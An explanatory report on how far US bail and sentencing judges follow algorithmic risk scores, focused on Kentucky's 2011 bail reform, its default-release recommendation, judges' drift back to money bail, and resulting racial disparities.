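# How far judges and child-welfare caseworkers follow algorithmic risk scores

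## What a risk score is and what counts as following it

In US courts and child-protection agencies, a risk score is a number that a formula calculates from recorded facts about a person or family. It ranks them by how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Officials see the score before they decide, but the law usually leaves the decision to them, so a judge can jail a person with a low score or release a person with a high one. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), a study of bail in Kentucky, cites a 2020 survey that found such tools in use somewhere in every state's criminal justice system. Most use fairly old statistical methods. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, found only one tool that used modern machine learning in practice, at Pennsylvania's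 parole board.

Saying that an official "followed" a score can mean that the decision matched the score or that the score changed the decision. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because court and agency records show whether the decision matched the score but not whether the score changed it.

### Three decisions

In a bail decision, a judge sets the terms on which an arrested person may leave jail until the case ends. The judge may grant non-financial release, which requires no upfront payment, or set money bail, a sum the person must post before leaving. People who cannot pay stay in jail. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will get the person to court and keep the public safe. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, the period Albright studied, a pretrial officer (a court employee) interviewed the arrested person, then telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking to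 describe the person and the alleged incident. The judge decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. Mistaken detentions stay hidden, unlike some mistaken releases, because a person in jail has no chance to skip court or commit a crime outside.

At sentencing, a judge chooses the kind and length of punishment for a convicted person, and the chance of a new crime is only one consideration. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), named the four usual purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution, and segregation (keeping the offender apart from society). A risk score has no bearing on retribution, so a judge can accept a score as accurate and still depart from it. This makes a departure at sentencing harder to interpret than one at bail.

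The child-welfare decision usually starts when someone who suspects that an adult is abusing or neglecting a child calls an agency's hotline. A hotline worker either screens the report in, which sends it on for an investigation or a milder alternative, or screens it out, which closes it. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2022*, a commentary on federal statistics, hotline staff generally screen out reports that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency. Agencies received 4.365 million reports in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

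### From recorded facts to a recommendation

The steps are easy to see in Kentucky's former bail tool because a person could add up the score by hand. The final version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which the state used until 2013, had twelve yes-or-no questions. An arrest while another case was pending added 7 points, by far the most of any item. A past failure to appear in court, a misdemeanor conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each, and the lack of a verified means of support added 1.

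An invented defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and no verified means of support (1) scores 12 points out of a possible 24. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this defendant is moderate risk. A history of drug abuse would add 2 points and make the defendant high risk. Officers told judges the level but not the points, so a judge heard "moderate" for both a 6 and a 13, and "high" for a 14.

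Kentucky Pretrial Services, the agency that built the tool, derived the points from a regression model fitted to the state's own records. The model estimates how strongly each fact is associated with later misconduct when the other facts are held fixed. The usual measure of how well such a tool ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who missed court or was arrested again above a randomly chosen person who did neither. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, which is clearly better than guessing but still leaves many people in the wrong order.

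The ranking also compares groups of people with similar characteristics. According to a state manual that the Wisconsin justices quoted, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offense. Even at the statistical stage, somebody has to choose which outcome to predict. Tools often predict rearrest because records of it exist, although the number of arrests depends partly on police resources.

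People choose the cut-offs, the scores at which the level or the recommendation changes; the regression doesn't determine them. Kentucky's tool already had a cut-off between moderate and high when the legislature passed House Bill 463. The law, which took effect in June 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone at the low or moderate level. That covered 90 percent of cases, whereas judges had previously released people on those terms in 32 percent. Albright calculates that to match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to apply to scores below 4 instead of below 14. The scores would be equally accurate with either cut-off, so the choice between them is a policy decision about how many people should have to pay to leave jail.

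Elsewhere, local officials turn the scores into recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor points score for pretrial risk that many US courts use, does not include a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own table of release conditions to go with the scores, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. These tables can include considerations that the score leaves out. For example, a sample table from Mesa County, Colorado, in a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, gives a preferred outcome for each combination of risk level and seriousness of the charge.

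An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and policy also determines how much effort it takes. A Kentucky judge had to give a reason, but in practice a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk," were enough. A default is stronger than an ordinary recommendation because it takes effect unless the official changes it. Wisconsin's corrections department planned for some overrides. It expected staff to disagree with COMPAS, the commercial tool it had adopted, in about 10 percent of cases because of important factors the tool did not capture.

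### Four arrangements

Albright puts the possible systems on a scale, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

1. No score: the official decides from the case alone.
2. Score only: the official sees the score or the risk level, with no instruction on how to use it.
3. Score with recommendation: the official also sees an action attached to the score, and still decides.
4. Rule: the score determines the outcome and no human decides.

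A default is between a recommendation and a rule, and the less often officials override it, the more it works like a rule.

In June 2011, Kentucky's judges began receiving a recommendation along with the risk score, while the formula stayed the same. This was unusual because agencies often introduce the two together. When they do, a study comparing decisions before and after can't separate their effects. A judge who already knows that a defendant is "moderate" learns nothing more about that defendant from a recommendation to release. If the judge's decisions change anyway, something other than information about the defendant must be the cause. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge who released someone on a recommendation can point to it if the person commits a crime.

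Courts have treated scores as advisory. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a sentencing judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason. Influence is how much the score or recommendation changes decisions, compared with decisions made without it.

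An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Police arrest 100 people. The tool recommends release without money bail for 90 of them and money bail for the other 10. The judge releases 32 of the 90, sets money bail for the remaining 58, and sets money bail for all of the other 10. The matching decisions are 32 + 10 = 42, so the agreement rate is 42 percent. (Among only the 90 with a release recommendation it is 32 out of 90, or 36 percent. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so there only this narrower rate makes sense.)

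Now suppose we knew what the same judge would have done with the same 100 people without a score. In each case below, the judge would still have set money bail for the 10.

| Releases the judge would have made with no score | Releases with the score | Change in number released | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 32 people | 32 | 0 | 42% |
| 10 people | 32 | +22 | 42% |
| 60 people | 32 | −28 | 42% |
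| 32 people, 12 of them different | 32 | 0 | 42% |

If the judge would have released the same 32 people without the score, the score had no effect. If the judge would have released only 10, the score more than tripled the number of people who went home without paying, even though the judge still overrode it in most cases. If the judge would have released 60, showing the score reduced releases, the opposite of its intended effect. In the last row, the totals match but 24 people received a different decision, 12 in each direction. A researcher who compared only release rates would miss those changes.

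High agreement doesn't prove that judges follow the tool either. A judge who would have released exactly those 90 people anyway agrees with the tool every time, even though it has changed none of the decisions. In Kentucky's figures from before June 2011, many releases would likewise have matched a recommendation that did not yet exist.

Laboratory researchers can observe influence fairly directly by asking for a decision, showing the advice, and asking again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, calls the agreement rate the "agreement fraction" and distinguishes it from the "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Bail judges are not asked to decide twice, so the alternative is to compare groups. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some of its data, inferring how far people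 accepted advice from the gap between those who received it and a control group that judged the same cases without it.

In a courthouse, the comparison group may be cases for which a researcher withheld the score at random, cases from before a law took effect, or people whose scores fall just across a cut-off. The last two comparisons need care. Kentucky's 2011 law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so the mix of people before judges may have changed in the same month as the recommendations did. Albright had to drop those offenses from the data.

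Judges sometimes say whether a score influenced them. At Eric Loomis's sentencing, the trial judge said the COMPAS assessment identified Loomis as a high risk to the community, and listed the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. If so, the sentence matched the score without being influenced by it. But the judge was defending a sentence already given, and nobody could rerun the hearing without the score to check.

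### How much evidence there is

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut, and report frequent overrides. The evidence for this is thin. They describe one randomized field trial, of the PSA, in which judges who saw the score made wrong decisions about as often as judges who did not. The rest is mostly observational. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 such studies and found less incarceration where officials used risk tools (odds ratio 0.63).

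Dyevre and Shahvaroughi seem too dismissive in calling that reduction small. If half of all defendants went to jail without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would bring the share down to about 39 percent. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. More than half of the 22 studies carried a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Lawson and colleagues, who reviewed 21 articles on racial and ethnic disparities in 2024, also said there were too few good studies.

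The 2026 review also has gaps, some of which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and they warn that their selection may favor work they already knew. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The review does not cite Albright's paper, whose estimates for Kentucky do not seem modest. It covers only criminal justice, so its conclusions do not extend to the screeners who answer child-abuse hotlines.

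## Kentucky's 2011 bail law: judges changed course, then drifted back

Kentucky had pretrial staff and risk scores long before it had a rule about how to use the scores. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), the agency dates to the Bail Bond Reform Act of 1976, which abolished commercial bail bonding, in which companies post defendants' bail for a fee. State employees have interviewed arrested people and reported to judges ever since, and the Minneapolis Fed says the state began using risk scores the same year. According to Albright, the state started with a six-question form from the Vera Institute, a criminal justice research group, moved to the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment in 2006, and switched to the PSA in July 2013.

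Until 2011, judges could ignore the score. Officers could mention the risk level on the phone, but no rule required them to or tied the level to a particular action. Even so, Albright estimates that the level already played a part in about 80 percent of decisions.

House Bill 463 was a criminal justice law of about 150 pages that covered much more than bail. Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, straining the state budget. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal advocacy group, write that supporters presented risk assessment as a "smart on crime" way to slow the growth in incarceration. The bail provisions took effect on June 8, 2011. Pretrial officers still telephoned judges, but they now had to report the defendant's risk level. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants,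 while the law set no default for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the default with a few words such as "flight risk".

The statute's wording affects how to read an override. As it stood in 2011, the Kentucky Revised Statutes section titled *Pretrial release and bail options* required the court to consider whether the defendant was a flight risk, was unlikely to appear for trial, or was likely to be a danger to the public. If the risk was low, the court "shall order" release, either on the defendant's own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond (a promise to pay if the defendant doesn't return). A moderate-risk defendant was to be released in the same way, with the court also considering extra conditions such as closer supervision.

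The duty in "shall order" applies only if the court finds that the risk is low or moderate, and the judge makes that finding. If the officer reported a low risk but the judge found a flight risk, the duty never arose. A later version of the section, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, adds that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" in making the finding, but doesn't require the court to agree with it.

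### Thirteen more without bail, four more out of jail

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using about 1.03 million cases from July 2009 to July 2016, roughly two years before the law and five years after. She tracked the release rate over time and looked for a break when the law took effect. This design, an interrupted time series, works well when a change is abrupt, because slow-moving causes such as the economy don't usually produce a jump in a single month. But it can't separate the effects of the bail provisions from those of anything else that changed in the same month.

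The jump in non-financial release was large, and it was concentrated where the default applied:

| Risk level | Non-financial release before the law | Non-financial release after the law | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | +22 |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | +16 |
| High | 5% | 7% | +2 |

The law set no default for high-risk defendants, and judges' treatment of them barely changed. If judges had become more lenient in general in the summer of 2011, the release rate for high-risk defendants should have risen too. The law's citation rule for minor offenses doesn't easily explain the rise either, because it should have lowered the release rate by removing some of the easiest people to release from judges' caseloads.

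Across all defendants, non-financial release rose by 13 points. That is less than the average of the table's rows, weighted by group size, so the overall figure must cover a somewhat different set of people or months. One likely difference is that it includes people who never received a risk level, such as those who refused the interview.

The share of defendants released on a promise rose by 13 percentage points, but the share who got out of jail at all rose only from 63 percent to 67 percent. Stevenson counted defendants as released if they left within three days of booking. So for every 100 people arrested, the law freed only about 4 whom money bail would have kept in jail. About 9 others left on a promise but would otherwise have posted bail within three days. The law saved them money and perhaps some hours in a cell, but it didn't affect whether they spent the following weeks in jail.

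These are net figures, so if judges also became harsher toward some defendants, more than 4 people would have gained release and a few others would have lost it. The three-day measure is also coarse, because someone who leaves after two hours and someone who leaves after two days both count as released.

Missed court dates and rearrests also rose after the law. Releasing more people would be expected to increase both, since a person in jail can do neither. But only 4 more people in 100 were released, so some of the missed court dates may have come from the 9 who would otherwise have paid bail and now had no money to lose by staying away. Either way, Kentucky didn't get what advocates of risk assessment had promised, which Stevenson and Doleac summarize as lower incarceration with minimal effect on public safety.

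### The change wore off

By January 2016, more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

Within a couple of years, according to Stevenson and Doleac, the overall release rate had fallen below its level before the law, even though judges were still granting non-financial release somewhat more often than in early 2011. People given money bail must therefore have been getting out less often than before. Higher bail amounts would explain that, and so would the citation rule, which left judges with more serious cases. If the citation rule was the cause, the falling release rate would be weak evidence that judges had become stricter. The decline in non-financial release is better evidence that they drifted back, though a more serious caseload could account for part of that too.

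### How far judges were from following the default

Stevenson and Doleac calculated in their brief that if judges had never overridden the default, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. Since 63 percent of these defendants were already being released, giving the other 37 percent non-financial release would have brought the rate to 100 percent.

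The brief gives the baseline, a rise from 63 to 67 percent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but Stevenson's article gives the same numbers for all defendants. Both can be right only if high-risk defendants left jail about as often as everyone else, which is unlikely because judges rarely released them without money bail.

If the article is right, the possible gain was smaller than 37 points. Suppose that of 100 defendants, 90 are low or moderate risk and 10 are high risk, and that h of the high-risk defendants get out. Before the law, 63 of the 100 were released. If judges always followed the default, all 90 low- and moderate-risk defendants would get out, plus the same h, for a gain of 90 + h − 63, or 27 + h. The gain would be 27 points if no high-risk defendants got out, and about 33 if they got out at the average rate, which would make h 6.3. So the 4 points should probably be compared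 with a possible gain of between 27 and 33.

The correction doesn't change the brief's conclusion. Judges achieved about one-seventh or one-eighth of what the law could have. Even the 27-point figure is optimistic, though, because some people stay in jail for other reasons, such as a warrant from another county.

The default covered about 90 percent of defendants, but judges used it in under a third of those cases, according to Stevenson. The brief, which compares judges rather than cases, reports that the median judge granted non-financial release to 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. (This figure is unrelated to the 37 points above.) The rate across cases would be lower than the median judge's rate if the judges with the most cases overrode the default most often, which fits with what researchers found about urban and rural courts.

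Some judges released more than 70 percent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. By comparison, the gap between low- and moderate-risk defendants in the table above is 26 points. Part of the spread among judges may reflect different caseloads, since a judge who sees mostly serious felonies has more reason to set money bail. Judges who decided only a handful of cases can also have extreme averages by chance. Albright counted 433 judges in Kentucky's data, but 114 handled 97.5 percent of the cases. Still, the effects of chance and caseload would have to be very large to explain a spread this wide.

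Rural judges also took up the default more readily than judges in and around the cities. Because Black Kentuckians live disproportionately in the cities, this difference between courts led to a racial disparity. *Disparate Justice*, a report by the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group that favors less use of money bail, emphasizes geography in its subtitle, "Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail".

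### Race

Based on the scores alone, the default would have covered almost the same share of Black and white defendants. *Race & Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a presentation of Kentucky data on 46,885 defendants, reports that 49.0 percent of Black defendants and 53.3 percent of white defendants scored as low risk, and 43.1 and 38.9 percent as moderate risk. The default applied to both levels, so it would have covered 92.1 percent of Black defendants and 92.2 percent of white defendants.

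Black defendants were rated moderate-risk more often than low-risk, and judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk defendants, so a small racial gap would appear even if judges ignored race. If judges had granted non-financial release at Stevenson's post-law rate for each risk level, regardless of race, 42 percent of Black defendants and 43 percent of white defendants would have received it.

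In Albright's 2024 version of the Kentucky study, which uses later data, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get non-financial release after the law took effect. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the law's default recommendation in every case. Before the law, the rates were nearly equal, at 31.2 percent for white defendants and 29.8 percent for Black defendants. The recommendation raised non-financial release by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright also compared people with identical scores and found that a racial gap opened after June 2011 at the scores that qualified for the default, but not at scores above the cut-off.

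Stevenson also found a widening racial gap in release from jail, but it vanished in a comparison of each court district with itself over time. Judges with mostly white defendants had become more lenient, and judges with more Black defendants had changed less. Similarly, in Albright's data, allowing each judge a separate response to the law shrank the racial difference in the recommendation's effect by 75 percent, from about 8 points to about 2, which was not statistically significant. This can happen because the share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky, from less than 5 percent in more than half of counties to more than 30 percent in a handful.

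In a hypothetical example, a rural county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and a city has 600 white and 400 Black defendants. Before the law, judges in both places grant non-financial release to 30 percent of each group. Afterward, the rural judges grant it to 50 percent of each group and the city judges to 35 percent. Statewide, 685 of 1,550 white defendants (44 percent) now get non-financial release, compared with 165 of 450 Black defendants (37 percent). A gap of more than 7 points has opened, although no judge treats anyone differently because of race.

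This explains the gap but doesn't remove it. The law applied uniformly on paper, but white defendants gained more leniency because the judges who took it up were mostly in white counties. In this example, a Black defendant in the city got 5 points of extra leniency, while most white defendants in the state got 20.

Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), seems inconsistent with this account. Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants, even in comparisons of decisions by the same judge. It is not obvious how individual judges could treat the two groups differently if comparing each county with itself over time shows no racial change.

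Stevenson measured whether defendants were out of jail within three days, while Albright measured what the judge ordered. If a judge releases a white defendant without money bail and sets a $250 bail for a comparable Black defendant who pays it that evening, the two cases differ on Albright's measure but not on Stevenson's.

Albright's 2019 finding also covers only moderate-risk defendants. About 43 percent of Black defendants are moderate-risk, so if the gap were 5 points at that level and zero elsewhere, it would be roughly 2 points across all Black defendants. That is about the size of the remainder that Albright's 2024 analysis couldn't distinguish from zero. The safest reading is that differences between courts produced most of the racial gap. Some judges may also have overridden the default more readily for moderate-risk Black defendants, but the evidence for that is weaker. Albright's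 2025 revision of the paper doesn't include the race results among its main findings.

It is harder to say why judges with more Black defendants responded less. In the 2024 version, a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation; the average response was 15 points. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives a judge less political protection in a racially mixed county, where voters may scrutinize lenient decisions more. To test other explanations, Albright collected data on 94 of the 114 busiest judges, including their race, gender and experience, whether they had faced an opponent in 2010, and how often the people they released had missed court or been arrested again. Controlling for these factors and local crime rates did not shrink the relationship much, but it lost statistical significance once Albright also controlled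 for whether a county was rural (fewer than 50,000 people). The data therefore can't show whether judges were responding to the race of their defendants or to something else about city courts, such as heavier caseloads.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the disparities to the risk assessment tools and suggests that the state might need to rework the algorithm. Reworking it seems to be the wrong remedy for most of the gap. Black and white defendants qualified for the default at nearly the same rate, and the difference arose when judges decided whether to use it. If the same judges overrode a better formula in the same places, the gap would stay about the same. The article's other suggestion, educating judges about the tools, addresses the problem more directly.

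### Why judges drifted back

Researchers have offered several explanations for why judges overrode the default, but not all of them explain why overrides became more common over time. A factor that was the same in 2011 and 2016 can explain why overrides were common, but it can't by itself explain the increase.

Stevenson and Doleac stress elections most as an explanation. Kentucky's judges run for office in nonpartisan races. Voters may punish a judge for a mistaken release but rarely notice a mistaken detention, so setting money bail is the safe choice for a judge. They also cite research showing that judges sentence more harshly as an election approaches. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, two successive governors supported bail reform, and jail populations fell sharply.

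But New Jersey adopted a comprehensive bail law, not just a risk tool, so the comparison can't show that the method of choosing judges made the difference. Virginia's judges, whom the legislature appoints, also followed their tool only in part. And Kentucky's judges faced elections when they took up the default in 2011 and when they abandoned it. Elections could explain the drift if the law's political protection faded, perhaps because judges could no longer cite a new, well-known reform by 2015. Nobody seems to have measured this.

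Overriding the default also stayed easy, since a judge could say "flight risk" as readily in 2016 as in 2011. But what judges knew about the consequences could have changed. In June 2011, they had a new statute containing the words "shall order" and couldn't be sure what would happen to those who ignored it. According to The Intercept, nothing happened, because Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for disregarding them. A judge who overrode the default a few times would have found this out, and so would colleagues.

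This explanation fits a sharp response followed by a slow decline better than the election explanation does, but it is still only plausible. Testing it properly would require comparing judges whose override rates were published or reviewed with judges whose rates were not, and Kentucky never set up such a comparison.

Doubt about the tool might also have mattered. Albright points out that the risk levels judges heard rank people without giving anyone's chance of missing court. A judge had no way to tell whether "moderate" meant one missed date in ten or one in three.

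However, the table of release rates suggests that judges largely agreed with the tool's ranking. Even before the law, they gave non-financial release to 35 percent of low-risk defendants, 15 percent of moderate-risk defendants and 5 percent of high-risk defendants, though many of them already knew the risk level. They disagreed with the legislature about where to draw the line, which the law set at a much higher risk than judges usually accepted. A more accurate score would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Judges who noticed more missed court dates and rearrests after June 2011 could reasonably have concluded, from their position, that the legislature's line was too generous.

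Evidence that the tool worked might have helped persuade judges, and Kentucky appeared to have some for a time. In 2014, the Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, published a report on the tool's first six months in the state. The foundation credited the PSA with reducing crime by released defendants by about 15 percent while judges released slightly more people. Six months is a short time for such a claim, because many cases would still have been open, with rearrests and missed court dates yet to come. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Stevenson and Doleac's figures, in which the release rate had dropped below its pre-law level by around the time the PSA arrived. The foundation later withdrew the report.

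Kentucky replaced its own risk score with the PSA halfway through the decline, so judges in 2016 were overriding a default based on a different score from the one they had accepted in 2011. It is unclear how much of the decline this explains. But the gain was already shrinking before the switch and kept shrinking afterward, which suggests that the formula was not the main cause.

### Who set bail

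The law influenced decisions even though the agreement rate stayed low. In the first months, about 13 of every 100 defendants went home without paying because of the law, while high-risk defendants, whom it did not target, saw almost no change.

For most of the people the default covered, a local judge still decided whether the risk was low enough to require release. That judge answered to voters in one county or a few neighboring ones. Two defendants with the same score and the same statutory default could have very different chances of release without paying, depending on where police arrested them. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy reports that nearly 60 percent of cases in the state are subject to money bail. As supporters described House Bill 463, the figure should have been closer to 10 percent.

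The 2011 law allowed judges to go back to setting money bail for low-risk defendants, because its default depended on a finding that it left to the judge. Some legislators have since tried to remove that choice. A 2019 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have barred detention on money bail for everyone whom pretrial officers could interview and identify, except for some high-risk defendants. A bill drafted for the 2026 session has the same aim. It would take the risk level from the assessment tool and allow money bail only in cases that the bill specifies.

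Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested on minor charges, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 percent.

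## Kentucky: the same score shown, recommended and made automatic

House Bill 463 both introduced the release recommendation and required officers to report the risk level, so either change could have caused the rise in non-financial release that followed. Albright tries to separate their effects in the April 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. After the bill, Kentucky's courts also began releasing some people without consulting a judge, so the state has now tried three of the four arrangements on Albright's scale: a score alone, a score with a recommendation, and a rule.

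### A fixed formula and a new recommendation

Albright studied first bail decisions in about 131,000 cases between March 18, 2011, when Kentucky Pretrial Services revised its formula, and July 2013, when it replaced the formula with the PSA. She chose this period to isolate the effect of the recommendation, which was introduced during it while the formula stayed the same and high risk still started at 14 points.

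The March revision moved some people between risk levels. The agency dropped a question, changed seven weights and raised the start of the high level from 13 points to 14. For example, a hypothetical defendant is on felony probation, has missed court before, has misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions and a history of drug abuse, and can't show a means of support. This person would have scored 13 points (high risk) before the revision and 10 points (moderate risk) after it. Less than three months later, the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone at the moderate level.

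Court records show each defendant's level but not the points, so Albright recalculated the points from the recorded answers. This let her tell a 13 from a 6, which the judges could not do. Her data are weakest for the period before the law, which lasted less than twelve weeks. For example, only 22 cases from that period had a score of 18.

### Before and after June 2011

Albright first used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law. Only the low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation, so subtracting the change in high-risk cases removes any general shift in leniency.

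Before the law, judges granted non-financial release in 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterward the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. The estimate is 16 to 17 points in an appendix table covering about 142,000 cases. The two groups had followed similar trends before June, and the result barely changed when Albright added or removed controls for the charge, the judge, the county and the defendant's race and gender.

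Non-financial release rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. For people who scored 0, it rose 14.8 points from 60 percent. For people who scored 13, it rose 10.1 points from 18 percent, a much larger proportional increase.

### Thirteen points and fourteen points

Albright's other method compares defendants who scored 13 points with those who scored 14. The two groups differ little, but after June 2011 only defendants with 13 points had a recommendation. After the law, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of non-financial release by 12.7 percentage points, from a base of 16 percent.

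Two other things also changed at the line. The judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", and the share of people with a felony conviction jumped from around 40 percent to around 60 percent just above the line. Both differences already existed before June, when nobody had a recommendation, and at that time crossing the line raised the chance of non-financial release by 6.5 points. Subtracting 6.5 from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, or about 40 percent of the base rate.

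This is well below the 10.1-point estimate from the comparison over time for people with a score of 13. Albright treats the two results as consistent, and the gap could be noise because there are so few weeks of data from before the law. The smaller figure seems the better guide to what happened near the cutoff, because it comes from comparing people who are nearly alike.

### Judges who had not been using the level

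The subtraction assumes that judges heard the level as often before June 2011 as they did afterward. If officers mentioned it less often before then, the word "high" had fewer chances to influence judges, so the 6.5 points understate the effect of the word and the 6.2 points overstate the effect of the recommendation.

Albright estimated how often this happened by comparing people on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. People with 5 points and people with 6 points had the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so she attributes any jump between them to the risk level the judge heard. The jump was 9.9 points after the law, when officers had to give the level, and 7.9 points before it. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that the level already played a part in about 80 percent of decisions before the law.

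The correction at the line between 13 and 14 then takes three steps:

1. If the extra felony convictions made no difference to judges, the whole 6.5-point jump before the law came from the word "high". Since only 80 percent of decisions used the level, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points.
2. In the other 20 percent of cases, judges began using the level only after the law. That could account for up to 0.20 × 8.1, or 1.6 points, of the 6.2.
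3. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Compared with the base of 16 percent, that is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

Albright writes that most of the original 50 percent effect survives the correction, but the 50 percent is an average over everyone at the low and moderate levels, while the 30 to 40 percent applies to people near the line. An earlier version of Albright's paper and McKay's (2025) article *Who decides?*, in the Minneapolis Fed's magazine, both give 50 percent for people near the line.

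The lower end of the range depends heavily on the estimate that judges used the level in 80 percent of cases before the law. By the same arithmetic, if they had used it in only 60 percent, the recommendation's effect could be as low as about 2 points, and at 50 percent it could be zero. The 80 percent estimate comes from the same short period before the law, and it assumes that judges who started using the level in June reacted to it as other judges already did. So we can't conclude from the correction alone that the recommendation had an effect.

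In her other check, which doesn't rely on the 80 percent, Albright looked at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk points, about 7 percent of cases. Judges learn nothing new when they hear that someone with a minor charge, no record and a verified home and income is "low risk." Yet non-financial release for this group rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, relative to high-risk cases. Newly heard risk levels are unlikely to explain that rise.

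Both methods separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, but neither separates it from the effect of putting the recommendation in a statute. Kentucky's legislature wrote the recommendation into law with the words "shall order", and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason. The same advice in a table written by county officials, or in a software vendor's report, might have had a smaller effect. Some evidence suggests that recommendations matter in other settings. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges' sentences moved with the mistakes, even though the facts of the case were the same. She also cites David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations.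 The agency changed its risk score at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two effects.

### The blame model

Albright explains the rise with a simple model of a judge who cares about reputation. If the judge releases someone without money bail and the person misses court or commits a crime, people blame the judge. If the judge sets money bail and the person stays in jail, the judge bears some smaller cost for the detention. The model assumes that judges face no blame when someone pays bail and then misbehaves, because the public sees money bail as the cautious choice. The judge sets money bail when:

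chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

A recommendation to release does not change the two chances, because the judge already knew the risk level. It does lower the blame on the judge, who can point to the legislature. The model predicts no change for high-risk defendants, because they have no recommendation.

As an invented example, suppose money bail gives a defendant a 50 percent chance of staying in jail, and a detention brings the judge 2 units of criticism. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose also that the judge receives 10 units of blame for misconduct without a recommendation and 6 units with one.

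| Chance of misconduct | Expected blame, no recommendation | Decision | Expected blame, with recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | Release | 0.48 | Release |
| 15% | 1.5 | Money bail | 0.9 | Release |
| 30% | 3.0 | Money bail | 1.8 | Money bail |

Only the middle defendant's outcome changes, although the judge's view of all three is the same as before. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10 percent. With one, the limit rises to about 17 percent. A judge can be influenced by a recommendation and still override it, as happens with the 30 percent defendant.

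The model could also describe the drift back toward money bail that Stevenson found. If the protection wore off and blame rose from 6 units to 8, the middle defendant's expected blame would be 1.2, and the judge would set money bail again. Albright's data can't be used to test this because they end in June 2013 and cover only the early part of the drift.

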